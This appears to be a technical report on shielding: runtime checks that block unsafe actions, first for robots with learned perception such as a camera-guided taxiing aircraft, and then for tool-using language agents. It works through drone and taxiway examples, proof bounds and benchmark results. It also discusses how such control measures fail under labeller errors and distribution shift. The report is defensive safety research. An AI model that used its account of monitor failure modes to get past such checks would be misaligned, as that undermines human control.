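# Does shielding a language agent differ in kind from shielding a robot that relies on learned perception?

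## What a shield does, and what the dispute is about

Shielding is a method for keeping an autonomous system safe while it runs. The shield checks each action the system proposes against a safety model, which is a simplified description of the world's possible states, the actions open to the system, and the transitions those actions cause. If a proposed action could lead to a forbidden state, the shield blocks it or replaces it with another. The system is often a neural network that nobody can verify from the inside, but the method can still be used because the shield examines only the proposals.

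Computer scientists first built shields for reactive programs, which run continuously and respond to inputs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) extended the idea to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, and engineers have since tried it on robots and in autonomous driving. The newest candidates are language agents, in which a large language model chooses actions step by step. Researchers disagree about whether shielding a language agent differs in kind from shielding a robot. The disagreement depends on how people compute shields, so this section explains that first.

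### A shield worked by hand

The usual safety model is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and probabilities for each possible next state that depend only on the current state and action. The designer marks certain states as forbidden. The model can also handle rules about sequences of events, because the designer can include the relevant history in the state. For example, a state can record that the valve opened one second ago as well as that the tank is half full.

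*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) explains shielding with a parcel drone on a grid. A simplified version of the example is small enough to solve on paper. Its grid has five columns, numbered 1 to 5 from west to east, and three rows, A to C from south to north. A building fills column 5, and there is only open air above row C. The drone has two commands, north and east. Whichever it chooses, a south-west wind sometimes carries it one cell north and one cell east.

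The computation assumes the worst possible wind at every step. It starts with the set of forbidden cells, 5A, 5B and 5C, and works backwards. In each round it adds every cell where, whatever action the drone takes, the wind could push the drone into a cell already in the set.

The first round adds 4A to the set, because flying north from there can end in 5B and flying east must end in 5A or 5B. It also adds 4B, because flying north from there can end in 5C and flying east always hits the building. It does not add 4C, because a drone that flies north from there clears the roof with or without wind. The second round adds 3A, although it is two cells from the building, because flying north from there can end in 4B and flying east ends in 4A or 4B, both now in the set. It does not add 3B, because flying north from there leads to 3C or 4C. The third round adds nothing, so the computation stops.

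The cells left over are what game theorists call the winning region. The finished shield is a lookup table that allows a command only if every cell the drone might land in lies inside that region:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | north, east | north, east | north, east | north | building |
| B | north, east | north, east | north | lost | building |
| A | north, east | north | lost | lost | building |

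The shield forbids east in cell 2A, where a crash is still three moves off. The point of the method is to look ahead in this way. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before any monitor could detect a fall. They also work through the example of a 100-litre hot-water tank whose valve must hold each setting for at least three seconds. Up to two litres can flow in per second while possibly none flows out, so the shield must prevent the valve from being opened once the level is above 93 litres.

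A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions, while a post-shield replaces the agent's choice if it is unsafe. Both use the same table.

### The absolute form and the threshold form

The shield just computed is the classical, absolute form from Alshiekh and colleagues, which blocks every action after which the environment could force harm. An agent that starts in the winning region never reaches a forbidden state, and the shield never interferes with an agent that was going to stay safe anyway. Both properties are hard to preserve in later forms. The drawback of an absolute shield is that it treats a remote possibility of harm the same as a likely one. If wind could push the drone into a forbidden state from any position, the shield may ground it.

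The second form tolerates some risk. It blocks an action if the probability of then reaching a forbidden state within a fixed number of steps would exceed a threshold, even if the agent took the safest available action from then on. Suppose the wind deflects the drone one time in twenty. From 4B the best command is north, with a 5 per cent chance of a crash. From 3A, north carries a risk of 0.25 per cent (one chance in twenty of landing in 4B, then one in twenty of hitting the building), and east a risk of about 9.5 per cent. With a threshold of 3 per cent, the shield now allows east from 2A, which the absolute shield blocked, because the risk is under a quarter of a per cent. In 4A and 4B no command meets the threshold, so the designer has to supply a fallback such as landing.

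Limiting the risk of each action does not keep the risk of the whole run under the same limit. Könighofer and colleagues show this with a chain of states in which action A is harmless and action B leads to disaster one time in ten. The designer wants a risk of at most 0.1 over four steps. The shield allows B at every step, because B followed only by A would stay within the limit. An agent that picks B four times in a row ends in disaster with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) prove that if a shield allows only actions with risk at most λ, the risk over n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ, which is the 34 per cent in this example. Their theorem assumes that the agent starts in a safe state, never reaches a state where the shield allows nothing, and always knows which state it is in.

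*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier version that compares each action with the safest one available in the same state, so the list of allowed actions is never empty. But the shield allows the safest action even when that action is unsafe, so the comparison doesn't bound the risk over the whole run.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that no cleverer rule removes the difficulty. Informally, their proof imagines an agent sent at random, with equal probability, into one of two rooms, each with a fatal door and a harmless one. The limit on the risk of death is one half, so an agent that would take the fatal door in only one of the rooms is within the limit. The shield has a record of only one run, so it cannot tell what the agent would have done in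 the other room. If it leaves both fatal doors open, an agent that takes the fatal door in either room is certain to die. If it closes one, it interferes with an agent that would have taken only that fatal door and was therefore within the limit. A shield for probabilistic safety therefore cannot both guarantee safety and leave every safe agent alone, even on a robot with perfect sensors.

### What the computation takes for granted

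Both forms rest on four assumptions, and most of the argument about language agents concerns one or another of them.

- The model is finite. The world need not be: Alshiekh and colleagues allow a real environment with infinitely many states, provided that a coarse finite abstraction covers everything it can do. Their water tank becomes a game with 602 states. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the best current methods handle billions, partly because the designer can drop every feature that has no bearing on safety, such as the drone's destination.
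- The transitions are correct. An absolute shield needs a model that leaves out nothing the environment might do. A threshold shield needs the probabilities as well. The designer must also have marked the right states as forbidden.
- The labeller is correct. The labeller is the component, learned or hand-written, that turns raw input (an image, a web page, a tool's reply) into the states or facts the shield reasons about. In the construction of Alshiekh and colleagues it is a plain function from the true state to a label, with no allowance for error.
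- The designer knows the list of actions in advance, and the list is finite. The drone has two.

If one of these assumptions fails, the proof is still valid but no longer applies. Alshiekh and colleagues count the game as already won whenever the world does something the abstraction ruled out, so the shield has no further requirements to meet. A shield therefore offers a conditional guarantee, a proved bound on harm that holds only if the stated assumptions about the model and the labeller are true. Könighofer and colleagues write that a shield can ensure that the system never enters a state marked "collision", but cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. In a lecture in *Safe Autonomous Agents via Shielding*, Könighofer (2026) starts from the central assumption of the approach, that an accurate world model is available.

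### An aircraft and an assistant

Two examples recur in the following sections. The first is an aircraft that uses a camera to steer itself along a taxiway, an experimental Boeing system described in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023). A neural network called TaxiNet takes a picture of the taxiway and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle of its nose to that line. The aircraft must not be more than 8 metres from the line, which would put it off the taxiway, or have a heading error of more than 35 degrees, which would make it hard to recover. Păsăreanu and colleagues divide the permitted range into fifteen states, combining five positions with three headings, and the aircraft can go straight on, left or right.

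They use the model to analyse a fixed controller, but they publish few enough transitions that an absolute shield can be worked out by hand. Each of the fifteen states has at least one action that keeps the aircraft within both limits, so the backward computation stops immediately and the shield only has to block 14 of the 45 combinations of state and action. For example, an aircraft at the far left of the taxiway with its nose pointing left may only turn right, because going straight would take it off the edge and turning left again would push its heading past the limit. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a shield for a taxiing aircraft with different limits, 20 degrees and 0.8 metres, computed for an unlimited horizon and a risk threshold of zero. Scarbro and colleagues keep the fifteen states and add a small chance that wind or a faulty actuator changes the chosen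 action.

All of these shields depend on the aircraft's position, which the real system gets from TaxiNet, a learned model that makes mistakes. A shield is perception-dependent when its labeller is a learned model that can be wrong.

The second example comes from Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, a study of runtime safety for agents that use tools. An assistant acts for a user through two programs, one that sends an email (arguments: recipient and body) and one that transfers money (arguments: recipient and amount). It has to keep three rules:

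1. It never emails personal data to a recipient who is not on an approved list.
2. It never lets a day's transfers to any one recipient exceed a cap.
3. Once the user has revoked its access, it sends nothing further.

A language agent acts by making tool calls and by writing free text. A tool call is a structured request to a program, with a name and arguments. Free text is natural-language output addressed to a reader, with no fixed structure. A single action often includes both. The assistant's request to send an email is a tool call. Its first argument is an address, which a program can look up in a list, and its second is the body of the message, which is free text of any length about anything.

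The assistant has as few commands as the drone, but each command carries data that can take endlessly many values. Ray therefore models an action as one of finitely many types, filled in with values from a domain that may be infinite. Much of the state is simple, though: a list of approved recipients, a running total for each recipient and day, and a flag that records whether access is still allowed. Ray holds that a program can check the second and third rules against this state, but that the first depends on a semantic predicate, a yes-or-no fact about meaning (such as "this message contains personal data") that no exact test decides.

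### The dispute, and a test for settling it

Some researchers hold that shielding does not carry over to language agents, because text has no fixed state, no bounded meaning and no physics. Ray draws a more measured contrast. Shields assume a finite model and a state that can be checked exactly, while a language agent's guard relies on a fallible judge and must handle actions with unbounded data. Ray still places such a guard in the same lineage as the shield of Alshiekh and colleagues. Researchers on the other side answer that robots with cameras have operated without exact checking for years and that their models were always approximate, so the difference is one of degree. They can also point to systems that already apply classical shielding methods to tool calls. *MENTOR* (2026) describes one where language models translate a written manual into formal rules, which a standard procedure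 turns into a finite two-player game between agent and environment, much like the one between drone and wind.

Both sides could agree on every fact about the aircraft and the assistant and still disagree, because "degree" and "kind" have no fixed meaning. Settling the dispute requires a test that both sides can apply before they know the answer. The rest of this report uses its own test, which none of the works named above proposes. Two cases differ in degree if one theorem covers both with different parameter values. They differ in kind if an assumption the theorem needs fails in one of them, or if nobody can estimate a quantity the theorem needs.

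The bound from Scarbro and colleagues illustrates the test. Suppose a robot's shield allows actions with a risk of up to 1 per cent, and an assistant's shield has to allow up to 10 per cent to get anything done. Over twenty steps, the bound is about 18 per cent for the robot and about 88 per cent for the assistant. The difference is one of degree because the same formula gives both figures, even though no one would deploy the assistant at that level of risk. Now suppose nobody can estimate the risk of a single action by the assistant, perhaps because it depends on what strangers will do with an email. The formula then gives no figure, so the difference is one of kind, even if the assistant behaves rather well.

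Whether the aircraft and the assistant differ in kind also depends on the theorem used to compare them. Neither qualifies for the absolute guarantee of Alshiekh and colleagues, because that guarantee requires a labeller without errors and even the aircraft's TaxiNet makes many. If the two cases can be separated, doing so requires a theorem that holds for the aircraft despite its perception errors, and then a check of whether the assistant meets that theorem's assumptions. The answer may differ among the assistant's three rules, and it may change if a new theorem with weaker assumptions covers a case that the old one excluded.

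Readers who find this test too dependent on theorems could use other standards. An engineer might ask only whether the same construction produces a working shield in both settings. By that standard, *MENTOR* is strong evidence for a difference of degree, at least for tool calls, though a working shield may still guarantee very little. A regulator might prefer to compare measured rates of harm and of over-blocking (blocking safe actions). Those rates are easier to obtain than proofs, but they change with every new model and do not bound what a determined attacker could achieve. Someone who thinks the test leads us to find differences of kind too easily could require the obstacle to be permanent, so that a failed assumption would not count if more data or a better labeller could repair it.

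## How robotic shields cope with learned perception and approximate models

Robotics researchers have built several kinds of shield for labellers that make mistakes. These shields differ mainly in what the designer must know about those mistakes.

One early approach proved safety on the assumption that perception was correct. In *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Hunt, Fulton and colleagues trained agents that act on raw pixels. An object detector locates the objects that matter for safety in each image, and a checker uses their positions to allow only actions that satisfy a proved rule about how the objects move. The agents avoided all unsafe behaviour in simulated tests, but the proof no longer applies once the detector misses an obstacle.

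### Tracking every state that is still possible

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), Carr, Junges and colleagues drop the assumption that the shield knows the state. Their safety model is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP whose state is hidden and must be inferred from observations. For each state, the model lists the readings the labeller could produce there. The shield ignores how likely each reading is. At every step, it updates the belief support, which is the set of all states that fit the actions and readings so far.

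In the taxiway example, suppose the aircraft is either on the centre line or one band to the left of it, with its nose straight, and it turns left. Leaving wind aside, it is now one or two bands left of centre with its nose pointing left. If TaxiNet reports "one band left", and under the model this reading could occur in either position, both states stay in the set of possible states. Only a right turn is safe in both. If TaxiNet reports "on the centre line", and according to the model this reading never occurs two bands out, the state two bands out drops from the set and the aircraft may also go straight.

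The shield is computed backward, like the drone's, but over sets of states instead of single states. A set is winning if some strategy avoids every forbidden state no matter which state in the set is the true one. The shield allows an action only if every set that could result is winning.

Like the absolute shield, this one needs no probabilities. Carr and colleagues show that it stays correct for every system with the same possible transitions. If the only requirement is to avoid forbidden states, the model may also include transitions that never happen, as long as it includes all those that do. They add that if the model is less accurate than this, a shield with the same hard guarantee is generally impossible.

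The researchers tested the shield on six small grid worlds, including one where a rover must not run out of fuel and one where an agent must evade a faster robot. The shield reduced the average number of training episodes in which one learning algorithm broke the safety rules from 3,153 out of 5,000 to zero. After training, the unshielded agent still broke the rules in 1,023 episodes, compared with 5 for an agent whose shield was gradually removed during training. However, the grid worlds were themselves POMDPs, so the shield's list of possible readings was correct by construction.

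No one has a complete list of the readings a learned labeller can give in each state, because a mistake that never appeared in testing can still happen. If TaxiNet gives a reading that the model excludes for the true state, the shield removes that state from the set it considers possible and then protects the aircraft from dangers it does not face. But if the designer lists every reading as possible in every state, the camera no longer helps the shield narrow down which state the aircraft is in.

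Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, computed the support-based shield for the taxiway, using the recorded errors of a real taxiing network, and found no winning set. The shield blocked every action in 91 per cent of their test runs, and the aircraft failed in the other 9 per cent. They attribute this to the shield ignoring probabilities, which means it treats a state with a probability of 0.49 the same as one with a probability of one in ten thousand.

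### Tracking the states that are likely enough

Scarbro and colleagues ignore the least likely states by using conformal prediction, which turns a model's single guess into a set of guesses containing the truth with a chosen probability. Their labeller is a neural network that, like TaxiNet, estimates position and heading. For their experiments, they replaced the aircraft with a small wheeled robot on a simulated taxiway and collected 5,500 camera images labelled with the robot's true position.

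They set 825 of these images aside for calibration. In the standard algorithm, each calibration image's score is one minus the probability the network gave to the true answer. For 95 per cent coverage, the cut-off is the 785th smallest of the 825 scores. The set for a new image includes every answer whose score is no higher than the cut-off. For 99.5 per cent coverage, the cut-off is the 822nd smallest score, so the size of the sets depends on the few hardest images.

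The shield then needs only the ordinary table of allowed actions for a robot that always knows its state. It looks up every state in the set and allows an action only if the table allows it for all of them. If TaxiNet's output leaves open whether the aircraft is one or two bands left, and whether its nose is straight or points left, the set has four states, and turning right is safe in all four.

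Sometimes the shield blocks every action and the aircraft is stuck. Suppose the aircraft is at the far left and the heading set contains all three headings. If the nose points left, the aircraft must turn right, but if the nose points right, turning further right takes the heading past its limit. The same uncertainty about heading would do no harm on the centre line, because going straight is safe there for one step whichever way the nose points. Each of the fifteen states has an allowed action, so every stuck run on the taxiway is a case of over-blocking.

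Scarbro and colleagues end a run when the robot gets stuck. They suggest that a real system could take another picture, stop, or call a human operator. A taxiing aircraft can usually do this safely, but getting stuck may be dangerous for a system that has no safe way to stop.

They tested coverage levels of 95, 99 and 99.5 per cent with risk thresholds of 30, 20 and 10 per cent, on runs of up to 30 steps. For each combination, they calculated the probabilities of failing, getting stuck and finishing for a controller that always picks the worst allowed action, one that picks at random and one that picks the safest. They compared the results with those of a shield that relies only on the network's single best guess and so never gets stuck.

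With higher coverage, the robot failed less often but got stuck more often. At 95 per cent coverage it rarely got stuck and completed more runs than under the simple shield. At 99 and 99.5 per cent it completed fewer because it got stuck so often. Stricter risk thresholds also caused it to get stuck more often, although at 95 per cent coverage they mainly prevented failures.

Scarbro and Mangal later ran the conformal shield on the same simulated labeller with a different controller, trained by reinforcement learning. Over 20 steps at 99.5 per cent coverage, 12.5 per cent of runs failed, 85.5 per cent got stuck and 2 per cent finished. At 95 per cent coverage, 75 per cent failed, none got stuck and 25 per cent finished. The coverage level therefore does not predict how often a whole run succeeds.

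### What the conformal shield leaves unproved

The bound 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ from Scarbro and colleagues assumes that the agent always knows its state, and it is weak even then. At their strictest threshold, λ = 0.1, the bound over 30 steps is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 0.96, which guarantees only that a run has at least a 4 per cent chance of staying safe.

The labeller's errors come on top of that. At 95 per cent coverage, the true state is missing from the set up to 5 per cent of the time. If the miss rate were 5 per cent and misses were independent, a 30-step run would have a 79 per cent chance of at least one (1 − 0.95³⁰). A miss does not always cause a crash, because the allowed action may also be safe in the true state. Misses are also unlikely to be independent, because glare that confuses the network in one image will probably still be there in the next. Coverage of single images does not show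 how misses are grouped, so at the same miss rate the share of runs with a miss could be anywhere from 5 per cent, if the misses all fell in the same runs, to 100 per cent, if they were spread evenly.

Scarbro and colleagues leave proving a bound for whole runs with a fallible labeller to future work. They also leave open a weaker, single-step guarantee that, with the chosen coverage probability, an allowed action leaves the robot in a position from which some strategy keeps the risk below the threshold, assuming it perceives everything correctly from then on. This guarantee would be easy to establish if the calibration images came from the same distribution as the images the shielded robot sees, but they do not.

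### Two ways in which the calibration data can mislead

Conformal prediction assumes exchangeability, meaning that calibration cases and later cases could be swapped without changing their joint distribution. Scarbro and Mangal distinguish two ways a robot can break this assumption.

Control-based shift happens when the robot visits different states from those in the calibration data because a different controller is choosing the actions. The environment and the labeller are unchanged, so the labeller is as good in each state as before. Suppose its sets contain the truth 97 per cent of the time near the taxiway's centre line and 77 per cent of the time near the edge. If nine in ten calibration images come from near the centre line, overall coverage is 95 per cent. If the controller then spends half its time near the edge, coverage falls to 87 per cent.

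Adding a shield is enough to cause this kind of shift, because it changes the robot's actions and therefore where it goes. Scarbro and colleagues suggest calibrating, building the shield, collecting new images while it runs, and calibrating again, repeatedly. They have not tested whether this process converges. Statisticians have also extended conformal prediction to some kinds of shift, and Scarbro and Mangal accept that control-based shift alone does not rule out using the method.

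Deployment shift is a change in the labeller's error rates within a state. Fog, a dirty lens or new paint on the taxiway might make TaxiNet misread the far-left position twice as often as it did in testing. Scarbro and Mangal also count the mismatch present from the start because error rates estimated from limited data never exactly match the true ones. Calibrating on the right states does not help if the images there look different in deployment.

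The support-based shield handles both kinds of shift better than the conformal shield does. It uses no information about how often the robot visits each state, so control-based shift does not affect it. It also tolerates any rise in error rates, as long as no reading occurs that the model excludes. As a result, however, it is too cautious to use on the taxiway.

### Putting ranges on the error rates

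Scarbro and Mangal keep the probabilities but allow for inaccuracy in them by using an interval POMDP, in which each error rate is a range instead of a single number. They assume that the transitions are known exactly and estimate only the labeller's errors from data.

They first sort labelled images by true state and count how often the network gave each reading in each state. They then calculate a confidence interval for each rate with a standard exact method (Clopper–Pearson). If the network misreads 5 images out of 100 taken in one state, the 95 per cent interval for that error runs from about 1.6 to 11.3 per cent. If it never makes a certain mistake in 100 images, the interval still runs up to 3.6 per cent, so that mistake remains possible in the model.

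All the intervals must be correct at once, which makes them wider. The taxiway model has 16 states, counting failure as one, and 16 readings, which gives 256 rates. To be 95 per cent sure that every interval is correct, Scarbro and Mangal's simplest method divides the 5 per cent chance of error among the rates, so each interval may be wrong about one time in 5,000. This raises the upper limit for the mistake that never occurred in 100 images from 3.6 to about 8.8 per cent. They note that the method is cautious and that a designer who could justify more assumptions about the errors could use narrower intervals.

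While the robot runs, the shield keeps a range of beliefs, where a belief assigns a probability to each state. Scarbro and Mangal give an example with two states. The shield starts out believing that state 1 has a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. The labeller then gives a reading that occurs between 70 and 90 per cent of the time in state 1, and between 20 and 40 per cent of the time in state 2. Bayes' rule gives the lowest new probability of state 1 when every quantity takes its least favourable value:

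0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.54

The most favourable values give about 0.87. An action that is safe only in state 1 is safe with probability at least 0.54. The shield allows the action if the required probability β is 0.5 and blocks it if β is 0.6. A shield that used the midpoint of every range would calculate a probability of 0.73 and allow the action at either value of β.

With more states, the exact set of possible beliefs becomes too complicated to store, so the shield encloses it in a simpler shape with an upper and a lower limit for each state's probability. The shape may include impossible beliefs, which can make the shield block a safe action but cannot make it allow an action that the exact calculation would have blocked.

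### What the interval shield guarantees

Scarbro and Mangal prove a lower bound on the probability that a robot with a fallible labeller stays safe for a whole run. The bound depends on β and on γ, which is the smallest probability that the system stays in its safe region after an action that the table for perfect perception allows. If every true error rate lies within its interval, a run of H steps stays safe with a probability of at least (βγ)^H. The rates all lie within their intervals with a chosen confidence, such as 95 per cent. The uncertainty comes from which images the designer happened to collect.

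A theorem like this can be used to compare the aircraft with the assistant. Its conditions are:

- The states, actions and readings are finite in number.
- The transition probabilities are known.
- The designer has labelled examples from each state.
- The chance of each reading depends only on the current state and stays within its interval.
- The run starts in the safe region and always takes an action that the shield allows, so it never gets stuck.

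The condition on readings deserves more attention than the others because cameras can easily break it. The proof lets the error rates change from step to step, as long as they stay within the intervals. But if glare makes the network misread one image, its chance of misreading the next may be far above the upper limit, even if its average error rate over many days is well below that limit. The intervals also shrink as the designer collects more data. They then describe the test conditions more accurately but leave less room for the higher error rates that fog may cause, so a large data set from clear days gives little protection against deployment shift.

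The bound is weak at the settings Scarbro and Mangal tested. In their models γ is 1, so the bound is β^H. For 20-step taxiway runs, it guarantees that 12 per cent stay safe with β = 0.9 and 36 per cent with β = 0.95. In simulation, 74.5 and 66 per cent of runs avoided failure, respectively. A guarantee of 99 per cent over 20 steps would need β to be about 0.9995, far stricter than any setting they tried.

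| Shield | What it needs to know about the labeller | After control-based shift | After deployment shift | What is proved with a fallible labeller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support-based | Which readings are possible in each state | Still valid | Valid unless an excluded reading occurs | No forbidden state is ever reached |
| Conformal | How it scores on calibration images like those met later | Not valid without a correction | Not valid | Coverage of single images, but nothing about whole runs |
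| Interval | A range for each error rate | Still valid | Valid while the rates stay in range | Safety over H steps with probability at least (βγ)^H, with a chosen confidence in the data |

### Results on four benchmarks

Scarbro and Mangal compared five shields on four simulated tasks. TaxiNet is the taxiway task, run for 20 steps. Obstacle is a grid world with hidden traps, with 50 states but only 3 different readings. CartPole involves balancing a pole on a moving cart, with 82 states and 82 readings. Refuel is a grid world with 344 states and 29 readings, in which the agent must neither crash nor run out of fuel. Obstacle and Refuel come from Carr and colleagues' tests. The original Refuel was so easy that a trained controller hardly needed a shield, so Scarbro and Mangal hid the readings that revealed a crash or an empty tank.

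The experiments also included three shields simpler than the interval and support-based ones. The memoryless shield uses only the latest reading. The single-belief shield remembers past readings but treats each estimated error rate as exact. The sampled shield checks 500 beliefs from within the intervals instead of enclosing every belief the intervals allow, so it is faster but has no proven guarantee.

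Each entry in the table gives the percentages of 200 runs that failed, got stuck and finished safely, at the setting that gave each shield its fewest failures. The true error rates were drawn from within the intervals.

| Shield | TaxiNet | Obstacle | CartPole | Refuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | 25.5 / 21.5 / 53 | 5.5 / 80.5 / 14 | too slow | too slow |
| Sampled | 26.5 / 26.5 / 47 | 8.5 / 86 / 5.5 | 0.5 / 0 / 99.5 | 0 / 100 / 0 |
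| Single-belief | 35.5 / 15.5 / 49 | 16 / 52.5 / 31.5 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | 0 / 84 / 16 |
| Memoryless | 8.5 / 91.5 / 0 | 1 / 99 / 0 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | 0 / 97.5 / 2.5 |
| Support-based | 9 / 91 / 0 | 1 / 99 / 0 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | too many sets |

On CartPole the readings almost identify the state, and every shield that could run did well. On Obstacle the readings reveal so little about the state that most of the shields mainly stopped the agent from moving. TaxiNet lies in between. The interval shield's failure rate there was 10 percentage points lower than the single-belief shield's, but with 200 runs each, their 95 per cent confidence intervals (20 to 32 and 29 to 43 per cent) overlap slightly.

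A quarter of the taxiway runs still failed under the interval shield. Scarbro and Mangal attribute this mainly to the labeller, because several positions are often plausible for a single reading. A shield can prevent overconfident steering, but it cannot supply information missing from the camera input.

The ranking changes if each shield uses the setting that lets the most runs finish safely. The single-belief shield then completes 63 per cent of taxiway runs and fails in 36 per cent, while the interval shield completes 53 per cent. On Refuel, the memoryless shield completes 97 per cent of runs, far more than the more careful shields, and fails in 3 per cent. An operator who cared mostly about finished runs would often choose a shield without a proof.

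Scarbro and Mangal also searched the intervals for the fixed error rates that caused the most failures, a milder test than letting an attacker alter the images. Under these rates, the interval shield failed in 27 per cent of taxiway runs and got stuck in 34.5 per cent, while the single-belief shield failed in 37.5 per cent and got stuck in 14 per cent. The gap in failures nearly closed in a further test that varied the width of the intervals. The best interval setting failed in 27 per cent of runs and got stuck in 19.5 per cent, while the best single-belief setting failed in 29.5 per cent and got stuck in 0.5 per cent.

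The interval shield is also slow. At every step it solves at least two optimisation problems for each state, and each problem grows with the number of states. On the taxiway a decision took 83 milliseconds on average, compared with about 0.009 milliseconds for the single-belief shield. That is fast enough for a slow aircraft, but Scarbro and Mangal found the method impractical for CartPole, which has 82 states, and Refuel, which has 344. The support-based shield does most of its computation in advance, but it also failed on Refuel because it has to consider sets of states. The 344 states have more than 10¹⁰³ possible sets, and although only some of them can arise, there were still too many to list.

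### When the transitions are approximate too

All three constructions treat the labeller as uncertain but assume that the designer knows at least which transitions are possible. This is a simplification even for the taxiway, where fifteen states coarsely summarise an aircraft's continuous position and heading. Scarbro and Mangal's theorem is about the finite model. They say that a designer could in principle account for the difference by lowering γ, but they do not work out how for any real system. Doing so could weaken the guarantee considerably. With β = 0.95, lowering γ from 1 to 0.99 reduces the 20-step guarantee from 36 to about 29 per cent.

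Other researchers have built shields without a hand-written model of the transitions. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) introduced latent shielding, in which the agent learns a world model from experience. The model predicts how a compressed description of the agent's observations will change after each action. Before the agent acts, the shield uses the model to simulate possible futures and intervenes if they contain violations. Goodall and Belardinelli developed the idea further in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) and tested it on Atari games. Their shield simulates many futures, estimates the probability of a violation from the share that contain one, and switches to a separate, safer policy if the estimate is too high.

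Such an estimate has two sources of error. The first is simulating only a limited number of futures, and running more simulations reduces this error. By a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality), about 740 simulations are enough to estimate the risk under the model to within 5 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence. The second is error in the model itself. If its next-step probabilities can be off by 1 percentage point in total at each step, a risk estimated 20 steps ahead can be off by almost 20 points, however many simulations are run.

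A guarantee for this kind of shield therefore needs a limit on the model's error wherever the agent may go. Data can support such a limit in states the agent has visited often, but the shield matters most in rare, dangerous states, where data are scarce. Control-based shift makes this harder, because a change of policy can take the agent to states where nobody has checked the model. The model also has to learn what a violation looks like, so in practice the agent commits some during training. Scarbro and colleagues describe the guarantees in a 2024 follow-up by Goodall and Belardinelli as only approximate.

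## The case for a difference of degree

Most researchers who build shields for language agents treat the work as an extension of robotics. They rarely argue for that view step by step, but their papers together support an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. A robot that steers by camera has a shield with a labeller that makes mistakes and a safety model that somebody estimated or simplified.
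2. The shield's guarantee is therefore conditional, and holds only while both kinds of error stay within stated limits.
3. Engineers can build shields for language agents to the same scheme, with a labeller, a finite safety model and a computation that looks ahead.
4. The two cases therefore differ only in the size of the errors, which is a difference of degree.

The taxiway shields support the first two premises. TaxiNet often misreads the aircraft's position, fifteen states represent a continuous position and heading, and the interval shield's bound holds only while the error rates stay within their ranges. The argument therefore depends on whether the scheme works for language agents, and on whether sharing a scheme is enough to make the difference one of degree.

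### How its supporters put it

*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) makes the most general case. Ramnauth and colleagues accept that foundation models, large general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots, differ from robots in important ways, but they call the underlying technical problem "surprisingly similar". In both cases a learned system acts in a world it observes only partly, and small deviations can add up over a long run. Robotics engineers learned long ago not to trust such a system on its own, so they add a separate component that can override its actions.

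Ramnauth and colleagues apply this to conversation. In their Grounded Observer, one model drafts a reply and a second checks it against written constraints. The system can then block or regenerate the reply, or redirect the conversation. They have used it for small talk, for autism therapy at home and for calming pupils in schools. They don't claim absolute formal guarantees, because the system's estimate of its current state is uncertain and because social norms are hard to turn into checks.

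Other supporters use the language of control engineering. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) describes the language model as a feedback controller and the software around it as the plant, the engineers' word for the system being controlled. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) argues that harm from AI agents, like harm from cars, comes from a sequence of actions and their consequences rather than from the content of a single output.

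The main claim in these papers is that shielding transfers from robots to language agents. The conclusion that the two cases differ only in degree is stronger, because it also requires one theorem that covers both.

### A written manual turned into a game

*MENTOR* describes a shield for agents that must follow a procedural manual, such as a company's rules for booking travel. In its main example, an employee asks for a business-class trip from Toronto to Chicago. The manual requires a distance check before any booking, forbids flights under 500 km, and allows business class only if there is an urgent reason and no economy seat is available.

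The designer builds the shield once for each manual. One language model translates the manual into formal rules, and a second invents sample runs and labels each one as compliant or not. A conventional program then lists the cases where the rules and the labels disagree, and a third model coordinates the revisions. The process ends when no disagreements remain or after a fixed number of rounds. Agreement is some evidence, but not proof, that the rules match the manual.

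The rules about the order of events are in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. For a route from x to y, the first two travel rules and the duty to finish the job become:

- ¬booked(x, y) **W** checked_distance(x, y). There is no booking on a route until the agent has checked its distance, and none at all if it never does.
- **G** (distance_small(x, y) → **G** ¬booked_flight(x, y)). Once a check shows a distance under 500 km, the agent may never book a flight on that route.
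- **F** booked_ok(x, y). A booking must eventually succeed. Without this rule an agent could comply by doing nothing.

The rule about business class concerns an argument of the tool call, so a separate solver checks it. The solver can test a condition on a text or number without listing every possible value.

A standard procedure then turns the temporal rules into a finite game. The agent chooses a tool call, the environment chooses the result, and each position in the game records which requirements are still open. Solving the game identifies the calls that break a rule immediately or make a later violation unavoidable. It also identifies calls that make progress, so the shield can suggest one whenever it blocks a call.

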